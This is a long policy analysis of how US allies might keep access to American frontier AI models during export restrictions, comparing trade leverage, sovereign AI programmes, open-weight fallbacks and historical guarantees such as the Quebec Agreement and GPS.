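Suppose the US government orders American developers to stop serving foreigners, and this time the developers can reliably check nationality, so Americans keep their access. South Korea gets no exemption. Its government announces that it will block exports of high-bandwidth memory for American AI chips until South Korean hospitals, ministries and cyber agencies regain access to the models. Assume that SK Hynix and Samsung obey, and that Micron makes a quarter of the world's supply of this memory.

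In the first days, only South Korea loses anything it uses. Hospitals and software companies switch to Korean or open-weight models, and their work gets slower or worse. Investors sell shares in Nvidia and SK Hynix. American data centres run as before, and the plants that assemble AI chips still have memory in stock. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so an embargo that began on the same day would probably have done very little damage by the time the order ended.

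Within months, the shortage begins to affect the United States. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and planned to add another 100 evenly over the year. If stocks last two months, it adds about 17 units before they run out. For the remaining ten months it receives a quarter of what it ordered, or about 21 units. It ends the year with 138 units instead of 200, which is 31% less than planned. That would be a serious setback in a race with China, but the developer would still have more compute than when the dispute began.

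South Korea's losses grow faster. Its two memory makers lose income from one of their most profitable products. American toolmakers can stop sending spare parts to the memory makers' factories, and the Commerce Department can let the annual licences for their plants in China lapse. Brookings lists other likely American responses to a far less hostile joint effort by middle powers. Washington could attach conditions to the AI chips they need, use security relationships to discourage them, or restrict imports of their semiconductors under Section 232, a law on trade and national security.

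In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht warned that the United States might retaliate against an allied frontier project with tariffs on unrelated goods, or by ending intelligence cooperation and putting pressure on Europe over Ukraine. Leicht knows of no clever AI policy that solves this problem, because the ally needs more power in general. For Seoul, the obvious worry would be the American troops who help deter North Korea. Korean AI developers would also lose American coding agents, which Leicht thinks any serious competitor needs to get started.

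Over the following years, Micron expands with government help, and American buyers make sure they never again rely on South Korea to the same degree. South Korea permanently loses some of its memory business. The United States pays for new factories and loses trust abroad, and other allies begin to redesign their products to avoid American parts. Both countries end up poorer, but memory is a much larger part of South Korea's economy than of America's.

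The threat therefore works best during a fairly short period, after stocks of memory chips run low and before retaliation cripples Korean factories. Seoul would have to ask for something that Washington could grant quickly, such as exemptions for a list of hospitals and public agencies. A demand that the United States give up control over its models would almost certainly fail. The prospect of such a dispute might deter a long, general cut-off, but not a brief one.

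Forethought thinks allies need a more frightening alternative, and that the only one that makes sense is threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. It acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. If South Korea carried out the threat, it would strengthen North Korea's most important partner and probably lose its alliance with the United States. These harms would give Washington good reason not to believe the threat.

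Sim and colleagues prefer that coalitions of allies hold leverage in reserve as a deterrent rather than use it routinely. Brookings goes further and advises against using supply positions to apply pressure at all, since doing so would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid. It considers mutual dependence reason enough for restraint. This advice is sensible for most disputes, but the Dutch never threatened to use ASML as leverage, and the Americans who negotiated with them seem not to have worried that they might.

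### Why allies rarely act together

A group of allies could bear retaliation better than one country. Even a small group could do damage, because a chip that lacks one essential part is useless. The group would have to include the countries that could supply a replacement, plus enough others to share the burden of retaliation. For immersion machines, it would need the Netherlands and Japan, because Nikon is ASML's only competitor. No group of allies could completely cut off the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because one of the three suppliers is American.

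Every potential member would also have a reason to stay out. If South Korea withheld memory chips, Japan could say nothing and hope for an exemption from the American order. Washington has divided allies this way before, perhaps without meaning to. Once it had exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its equipment rules, they had something to lose by supporting South Korea, which had no exemption.

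Chatham House thinks pooling power works best when states face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline. It expects small groups, such as the Nordic countries or the Gulf states, to manage this more easily than the EU. European governments have not shown much discipline on AI so far. France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, according to Brookings, and member states still compete over where to put computing capacity, whose company should lead and who should pay. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) said that middle powers in general want to reshape the global order but have yet to work out how to cooperate.

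The AI Act partly solves this problem for the EU, because the Commission can investigate Anthropic or OpenAI on behalf of all 27 members. No such body exists for the supply chain. Even inside the EU, member states mostly control their own export licences, so the Dutch government decides on exports of ASML's machines and the German government on exports of Zeiss's mirrors.

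## Building national or shared capability

An ally that cannot make the United States keep supplying AI models can try to depend less on American models. Governments call such efforts sovereign AI, a term that covers four different aims: training a frontier model, running existing models on domestic machines, adapting open-weight models to local needs, and testing models independently. Almost any ally can afford to run, adapt and test models, but none has shown that it can train a frontier model alone.

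### What each aim costs

| Aim | Indicative cost | What the country still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one training run in 2026, and billions for the cluster | Chips |
| Running models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips, and a model to run |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model | The original model |
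| Testing models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to closed models |

The cost estimates come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe them as highly uncertain. Some of the frontier figures are based on a consultancy's work.

The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a government that set aside $300 million to match the models of 2026 would need about $1 billion to match those of 2027 and $3.7 billion for those of 2028. It would also need a cluster to train on, and one with 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and draws 130–180 megawatts.

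Price estimates for frontier AI often cover different things. A few hundred million dollars pays for one successful training run, counting only that run's share of the hardware. The $500 billion over four years in Leicht's *The Moonshot* is for a project that competes at the frontier. An ally that could afford only one run might have a leading model for a few months.

The cost of matching an older model's performance falls quickly. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took $50 million of compute in 2023 would take about $2 million in 2026, even on the same chips. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national model from scratch for $8–14 million on H100s.

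Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Harithas's figures imply a price of roughly $25,000 for an H100, and at that price the chips for one installation would cost about $1.6 million. A country's ministries and hospitals would need many installations, along with buildings, electricity and engineers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, and in July 2026 it assessed Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, CAISI. An institute can download and test an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, and the US government may be able to delay that cooperation.

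### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China. It listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026).

When the index came out in April, about 70% of the projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which uses data to June, puts the share with a foreign partner at 63%, with American companies still involved in four-fifths of those projects. The fall may overstate any decline in foreign involvement, because the index can count only the partners that projects disclose. Its entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists only Korean partners, but the developer trained the model on Nvidia chips.

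Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies still depends on American technology, only at another layer. The data centres still give the country some protection, because chips that are already installed keep working after a ban on sales.

Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the packages that Washington markets as sovereign AI. The buyer decides how to configure the systems and sets the rules for their use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control.

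Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, although the totals combine announced funding with money governments have already spent. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which is enough to run and adapt existing models but not to build ones that compete with the most advanced.

### Five allied programmes compared

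| | What it controls | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Public supercomputers, and a developer, Mistral | AI chips, frontier models, much of its cloud computing |
| Japan | Factory data, robotics and chip materials | AI chips, frontier models |
| South Korea | Memory chips, and several models of its own | Nvidia processors, frontier models |
| Canada | A developer, Cohere, and good sites for data centres | AI chips, frontier models |
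| Britain | A leading testing institute and growing public compute | AI chips, frontier models |

South Korea has the strongest record in building models. SK Telecom and its partners trained A.X K1 from scratch, with government support, and released the weights for anyone to use. The model has 519 billion parameters, but only 33 billion of them are active at a time. It learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

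6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Training the South Korean model took about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations that Schwab and colleagues use as the frontier threshold. The main training ran for about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s, or no more than 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost at most about $8 million. South Korea got a respectable national model for very little money, but it would need a far bigger effort to reach the frontier.

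Japan is concentrating on AI models for industrial machines. Its project to build them, Noetra, has 44 investors, and the participating companies include Sony, Honda and NEC. These companies have decades of production data that American developers cannot easily get, and they could train a shared model without moving the raw data out of each plant. But China has about 4.5 times as many industrial robots in operation as Japan. Brookings therefore advises Japan and its partners to concentrate on critical infrastructure, where Chinese suppliers face the most distrust.

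The EU has announced the largest plans but is moving slowly. In February 2025, it announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. In July 2026, the Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them with at most €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. The original plan called for about 100,000 chips at each site, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Mistral, the EU's best-known AI developer, relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

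Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public compute twentyfold by 2030. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. According to Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), the government's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit works like a venture capital firm. The unit has American ties through its investment in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, founded.

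Unlike Britain, Canada has a domestic developer of general-purpose models, Cohere, though it is not a frontier developer. All five countries still depend on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mostly diplomatic, because it can pay for domestic machines and testing, but money cannot guarantee that American models will stay available. The same seems true of the other four.

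### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government that loses access to American models would most likely switch to an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far behind this would leave it by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

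The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, but it then grew by a day every day, as it does for any copy a country keeps in reserve. A fallback that matches a three-month-old model when an ally installs it will match a fifteen-month-old model a year later unless someone supplies a replacement.

Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore be too low for unfamiliar work. On hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through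 most of 2025.

The future supply of open models is less certain than their current lag. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. An ally that refused Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay hardly matters, but a developer could also cancel a release for safety reasons.

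National projects that adapt foreign models face the same problem. Fourteen of the 25 projects that disclose a base model use Meta's Llama. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors, reports that Meta considers its newer model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to its Qwen models. Governments may therefore have to build their next version on a different family of models and repeat the work of adapting it.

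Washington might also restrict the fallback of using Chinese open-weight models. In July, 179 start-up founders and companies protested after reports that it was considering such limits. Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others then argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. An American rule could not control copies already abroad, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models. Washington could also require buyers of American chips to give up Chinese models.

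Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store model weights themselves, own enough machines to run them, and regularly practise switching to this backup. Few organisations will do this for every service. A hospital, for example, might keep only enough capacity for urgent summaries and let research wait, which would make the backup much cheaper.

### When a trailing model is enough

A model several months old is fine for most work, such as summarising patient records. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout. Much of cyber defence is also routine, including sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which software to patch first.

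Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation. But elsewhere, Interconnects observes that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A software company competing with American rivals could lose customers because of this gap, even though a tax office would never notice it.

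A lag is most dangerous in security. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used a simulated company network in which an attacker needed 32 steps to get from initial entry to full control. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers get. Even so, a cyber agency that used Kimi K3 to look for weaknesses in its own network would probably miss routes that a better model would find.

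How much this lag matters depends on which models the attacker can use. Published estimates measure how far open models trail the best American ones, but a ministry in Warsaw or Seoul worries mainly about Russian, Chinese or North Korean hackers. If the hackers use the same downloadable models as the ministry, neither has the better model. The ministry is worse off if Chinese laboratories keep their strongest models for the state, or if hackers reach American models through ordinary accounts, as a Chinese group did in 2025. In the second case, an order like the one in June could cut off the ministry, which is open about its nationality, but miss hackers who hide theirs.

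A better model would not solve every problem for defenders. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Against that threat, a ministry mostly needs to install updates quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a country with little money almost certainly gets more protection from such basic measures than from training a model. They call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". That seems right, because a trailing capability keeps a country functioning during a cut-off, but the country's cyber agency still has good reason to want the best American models.

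### Training a frontier model together

Several allies might be able to afford to build frontier AI together even if none can alone. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues (2025) argue that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article based on the blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. The cost of training does not depend on how many countries use the model, so members could share that cost and each run the finished model on its own machines.

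The partnership would guarantee its members access to its models and give them influence over how it trains and controls those models, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden. These are among the rights that the United States has been least willing to grant its allies.

The EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Britain together produce more than $30 trillion a year. They could afford Leicht's $500 billion over four years, which would take about 0.4% of their output each year, but their governments have not agreed on a way to raise the money. Brookings estimates that even a narrower effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, and that the most plausible European and national instruments could provide tens of billions. It suggests a European bond, but acknowledges that changes to the EU's budget and revenue need unanimity and that the legal basis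 for common borrowing would be challenged in court.

A joint project would still have to buy American chips. Brookings proposes shared stockpiles and support for chipmakers such as Rapidus in Japan and Samsung in South Korea, but accepts that these measures would not close the gap at the frontier. A frontier project needs much more compute every year, so if it were refused new chips, it could fall behind the frontier within a year or two, even though its installed chips would keep running.

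According to the article based on the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher who has spent ten years in California, so it measures possible recruits rather than available staff. The project would have to compete with American salaries, but its chances may be improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

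Members would have to agree on where to put the cluster, who may use it and when to release a model. According to AMC Insights, a frontier training run has until now needed so many chips in one place that no single European site could supply the electricity. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on ways for separate centres to contribute to one run. If that worked at frontier scale, no country would host everything, so governments would have less to argue about.

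Access would be harder to settle. If the only copy of the model ran in France, Japan would depend on French law instead of American law. Giving every member a copy would solve that, but thieves could then steal it from whichever member protected it worst. The partners would probably need common security rules and inspections before the first training run, but governments dislike letting others inspect their most sensitive computers.

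Supporters cite two European successes, the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades, but it publishes its results and has no commercial rival. Airbus is a closer parallel to AI because it had to compete with an American company, Boeing. It took about thirty years to catch up, which is far too slow for AI.

Allies could build a shared model as insurance in case developers stop releasing open-weight models, without seeking full independence. Leicht calls any attempt at full independence that stops short of the frontier "sovereignty theatre", which is fair if full independence is the goal. Training a model with fifty times the computing used for A.X K1, or 10²⁶ operations, would take about 77,000 H200 chips 73 days. One planned European gigafactory would have enough chips. At the same assumed rental price,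 the computing would cost about $400 million, or $80 million for each of five partners, before salaries and failed experiments. The result might be no better than the Chinese models that anyone can download today, but the partners could decide for themselves when to train the next one.

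## Guarantees of access

An ally that keeps buying American AI models will want a promise that the United States won't cut off its access. The promise is worth having only if it holds when a later president or Congress wants to break it. Britain had a similar written promise about atomic weapons, signed by a US president, and lost most of the benefit within three years.

### How Britain lost its atomic rights

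In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Under Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country could use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. A joint committee of three Americans, two British members and one Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle questions about the agreement's meaning. Britain therefore had a veto over the use of an American weapon, which is far more than the United States has offered any ally on AI.

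The rest of the text protected Britain less well. The two countries would share scientific research fully, but information about building and running large plants depended on case-by-case arrangements. The president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any commercial benefits after the war. The stated purpose was to finish the bomb quickly during "the present War", which left it unclear whether the agreement would still apply in peacetime.

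Roosevelt and Churchill tried to close that gap at Hyde Park in September 1944, when they agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. But they recorded this only in a secret note of their conversation. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so Churchill sent them a photograph of the British one, enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

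*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, traces how the United States and Britain came to disagree about atomic cooperation. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, President Truman answered that he had understood those words to cover only basic scientific information. Prime Minister Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, but much less where Britain would gain.

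Congress settled the argument with a statute, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). The Act barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, and it forbade the new Atomic Energy Commission to give fissionable material to foreign governments. An international agreement could override the Act only if it came later and had the approval of the Senate or of Congress. The Quebec Agreement came earlier and had neither approval. Britain's official record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists it as a treaty in force from the day of signature. But the British government did not publish it until 1954, and few members of Congress can have known about it when they voted.

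Britain still had some leverage because it was receiving half of the new uranium ore. Its stocks grew beyond its needs while the American programme ran short, so in November 1947 Washington decided to reopen talks. Under the resulting arrangement of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, and Britain got information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto. The Act, which Arneson names as the main obstacle to sharing more, did not change.

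### What brought cooperation back

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on weapons of its own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defense Agreement that July.

The United States has no agreement of this kind more comprehensive than its Mutual Defense Agreement with the United Kingdom, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-UK Mutual Defense Agreement fact sheet* (2024). The two countries have amended the agreement ten times. They used to have to keep extending the part on transfers of nuclear material and equipment, but the latest amendment, in force since November 2024, removed its end date (IPFM, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024).

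Even this agreement gives the supplier a lot of discretion. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), the two governments jointly decide what information they need to exchange for defence planning, training and military reactors. For weapon designs, the government that holds the information decides whether sharing it is necessary, after consulting the other. Cooperation has risen and fallen since 1958, according to *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024).

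Despite leaving this much discretion, the agreement has outlasted a dozen presidents, while the far more generous Quebec terms barely outlasted the president who signed them. This is probably mainly because Congress had authorised the later agreement. Britain also had designs and test results to offer in return, which few allies could match in AI. The later agreement's more specific wording helped too. Truman could read the earlier promise of "full and effective cooperation" almost any way he liked, and a promise of "trusted access" to AI models would be just as open to interpretation.

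### GPS and Galileo

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites less accurate. It stopped in 2000, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo. Russia restored its GLONASS network and China created BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friendly countries will duplicate a service that one state controls, because that state's assurances are "never fully credible".

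Europe pursued Galileo partly out of distrust and partly because it wanted a space industry. The American promise not to degrade the civilian signal was weak because the satellites could still do it. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have this feature. That was a much stronger commitment, because a later president could not reverse it without new satellites. The announcement came five years after European governments had agreed to pay for Galileo's development.

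Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016, so Europe relied on American restraint for a long time while it built the alternative. Galileo is also an unusually convenient backup, because a phone can use it alongside GPS and keep working with little disruption if one fails. A hospital, by contrast, has to test, pay for and maintain a second AI model separately. Woodward and Rogoyski add that assurances about AI are harder to believe than assurances about satellites, because the companies that provide the models have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

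### A licence exemption for named allies

The simplest guarantee would be a standing exemption in the export regulations. The Commerce Department would promise that American developers could keep serving certain allies without a licence even when it required one for all other countries. Britain has reportedly lobbied for a list of approved countries, according to *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. *The US AI Diffusion Rule*, published earlier by the same centre, lists a blanket rule with exemptions negotiated country by country as one possible replacement for the Biden administration's chip tiers.

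The department could create this exemption without Congress, as it did when it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its equipment rules, but it could also revoke it the same way. An ordinary exemption might not have applied in June 2026, because the department imposed the licence requirement by individual letter rather than by general rule. To be useful, the exemption would have to expressly cover requirements imposed by letter.

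An ally would have little recourse if the department ignored the exemption or withdrew it. The Export Control Reform Act removes most export control decisions from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies in court. A developer or customer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers, but that would be hard to argue if the department had first lawfully repealed its own rule.

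The safety risk depends on how the department defines an ally. An exemption for everyone in Germany would include a Chinese intelligence officer with a German account. Exempting only vetted institutions would be much safer. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to build such an exemption into their services, so that allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders keep their access even when the general public loses it.

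### Notice before withdrawal

A notice period would give users time to switch to an alternative. Either the developer or the US government could promise one, but only the government's promise would help if the government ordered the developer to cut off access. If the Commerce Department tells a developer to stop today, the developer has to stop, even if its contract with a German hospital requires a month's notice. The contract would probably excuse the developer, so the hospital would get no compensation.

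Woodward and Rogoyski recommend putting notice and transition terms in contracts where customers can get them. They think agreements between governments should go further and resemble assurances about energy and defence supplies. Under these agreements, Washington would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt some of their users and provide remedies. Allies should also ask for fallback rights to buy a substitute.

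Thirty days' notice could have kept allied users from losing the model in June, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. But the dispute might have lasted longer without the shutdown, which gave Anthropic and the government a strong reason to settle.

A 30-day notice period would give attackers time to exploit a known flaw, which is especially dangerous if the flaw lets anyone use the model to break into computers. The US government would therefore insist on an exception for emergencies, and officials thought the situation in June was one. A compromise would be to close the model to new and anonymous users immediately, block its hacking abilities, and give the notice period only to identified customers with low-risk uses, such as a hospital that summarises patient records. Developers would have to build and test those controls before an emergency.

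### A treaty clause

A treaty could bind later administrations more firmly. The United States might promise not to stop the supply of certain models to listed allied institutions except on stated grounds. The promise would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or a majority in both houses if the president submitted it to Congress as an ordinary agreement. A later statute could still override it in American courts, although the United States would remain in breach of international law.

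A treaty of this kind would not by itself preserve an ally's access. If the Commerce Department issued an order that broke the treaty, the developer would face criminal penalties for serving the ally, and the two governments would argue about the treaty afterwards. Atomic energy law has a solution to this problem. Under the current statute, as printed in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), any provision of the statute that conflicts with an international arrangement made after August 30, 1954 is "of no force or effect" for as long as the conflict lasts.

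Congress could add a similar section to the Export Control Reform Act. An order to cut off a protected hospital would then have no legal force, and the developer could keep serving the hospital without fear of prosecution. A future Congress could repeal the section, but it would have to debate and vote in public, which takes longer than issuing an order by letter.

The treaty could let an arbitrator order compensation for a breach. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* makes the standard objection that no authority above states can enforce the rules between them. This is true of the arbitrator's award, which Washington could refuse to pay. The objection is weaker for the section in the export law, because American courts could apply that section.

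The main safety risk is that a treaty could be too rigid to respond if a model turns out to be dangerous in a way the negotiators didn't foresee. The Mutual Defense Agreement suggests that the parties could limit this risk by guaranteeing routine uses by listed public bodies and leaving the most sensitive abilities to the supplier's discretion. Allies would get less than they wanted, but the narrower guarantee would be easier to keep.

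### Contracts with developers

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht calls government-backed framework agreements with major developers the most realistic solution for most middle powers. He considers ordinary subscriptions too unreliable because young companies keep changing their prices and products and leave customers little room to negotiate. OpenAI's existing deals with countries mostly cover single projects and could not supply a whole economy. He also acknowledges the worry that Washington uses technology deals to win concessions on other issues. A contract with a developer might partly avoid that problem.

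Contractual guarantees work well against risks that companies create, such as a sudden price rise or a decision to give foreign customers less computing power, because a court can enforce terms such as an agreed price. They work poorly against government orders, and they might not cover the next model. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations, a decision that RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to government pressure. A customer whose contract guaranteed only GPT-5.5 could not have claimed a breach.

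An ally can ask for more if it has something the developer needs. In an interview with Reed, Leicht said his preferred near-term strategy was for allies to join the American supply chain, including through compute-for-access deals. The ally would offer land, electricity and quick permits for data centres, and the developer would promise to offer its models to local customers at the same time and on the same commercial terms as to American customers.

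### Australia and managed dependence

Australia, a treaty ally with plenty of land and sunshine, has had the most detailed debate about such a trade. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, the United States Studies Centre advises it to accept that it will rely on American models and to negotiate the terms. The aim is for Australians to have models as capable as those Americans use, running on machines in Australia. The strategy has three layers, since Australia would have to deal with the US government, the developers and the data centre companies. The centre admits that Australia does not yet have an asset that gives it enough leverage.

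Data centres might become a guarantee of access. Anthropic was interested in building up to 5 gigawatts of capacity in New South Wales, three times what all of Australia has now, according to government emails described in the United States Studies Centre's *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW*. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, this would cost almost $200 billion. A company with that much invested in Sydney would lobby hard against an order that soured relations with Australia.

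Janet Egan, a policy researcher interviewed by Walker in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, thinks hosting the training of AI models gives a host country more leverage than hosting inference (running finished models for customers). That is plausible, because a developer can move customers' questions to another site fairly easily, but interrupting a training run could delay its next model. Most data centres in Australia host foreign-owned inference capacity, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests*.

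Australia could also ask for a share of the machines, as The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* proposes. One per cent of 5 gigawatts would be 50 megawatts, ten times what Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws. The contract could let Australia run an open-weight model on those machines if an American order stopped the developer's service. This would be worth more than a right to sue, but it would not guarantee access, because American export law applies to the chips wherever they are and Washington could object to the new user.

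Australia has asked for less so far. Its national principles for data centres, published in March 2026, favour projects that offer local innovators computing on good terms, according to The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*. w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* describes a memorandum that covers safety research, information about new models' abilities and risks, and workforce skills. Early information about a model is useful to a government, but it doesn't guarantee that a hospital relying on the model can keep using it.

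For critical uses, The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* calls reliance on negotiated access "a risk, not a strategy". This objection is convincing for systems that Australia could not do without for a few weeks. It is less convincing for everything else, since negotiation has already given Australia access to a model it could not have built. According to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, negotiated access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to look for weaknesses.

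A large data centre that trains frontier models holds copies of their weights, so Australia would have to protect any such site from theft and sabotage to the same standard as an American one.

### Model weights on allied soil

The strongest guarantee would be to let the ally hold a copy of the model. With Washington's agreement, the developer would install the weights in an allied data centre, where a local operator would run the model for hospitals and ministries. This is the nearest equivalent to building GPS satellites without the feature that degrades their signal, because the United States would give up its easiest means of breaking its promise.

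To guarantee its access, an ally would need more than a copy of the model on its soil. It would also need its own operator, its own staff and control of the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights. An American cloud company may already run a model in Frankfurt, but it obeys American orders there too. The June letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the developer in California had to renew the keys every day, the copy would stop working within a day of an order to cut off access.

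American law currently leaves room for such a deal. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the general control on model weights, along with the chip tiers, although the Commerce Department could still require a licence for a particular model by letter. The ally would therefore want advance written permission to keep running its copy and serving a defined group of users, whatever happened later. Without that permission, a German operator that kept running the model after an order to stop might be breaking American law and could lose access to American chips.

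If Washington broke the agreement, the hospital could keep using the copy of the model, but the developer could not send updates or repair faults, so the model would gradually go out of date. The copy would offer less protection if Washington also retaliated in other areas.

This option also carries the greatest theft risk. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model without limit, and nobody could recall it. Every new site gives thieves another chance. One defence is to limit how much data the site can send over its network. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes. If the data centre could send only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 280 days to copy the model over the network. That limit would still allow about five million short patient summaries a day. It would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so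 the site would also need guards, inspections and carefully chosen staff.

Under the Mutual Defense Agreement, both countries maintain agreed security policies for whatever they exchange, and neither may pass it on to a third country without the supplier's authorisation. The United States could reasonably ask for both conditions before letting frontier weights leave its control. It would also want a way to deal with a dangerous flaw. The ally could agree to install a fix within hours or suspend the affected uses, while keeping the right to continue the others.

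### The first day of another order

Suppose the Commerce Department repeats the June order, but this time the model is two years old and a German hospital uses it every night. The developer has about 90 minutes to comply.

| Guarantee | Is the hospital connected the next morning? |
|---|---|
| Licence exemption | Yes, if it covers individual letters and the developer can keep the hospital's account open separately |
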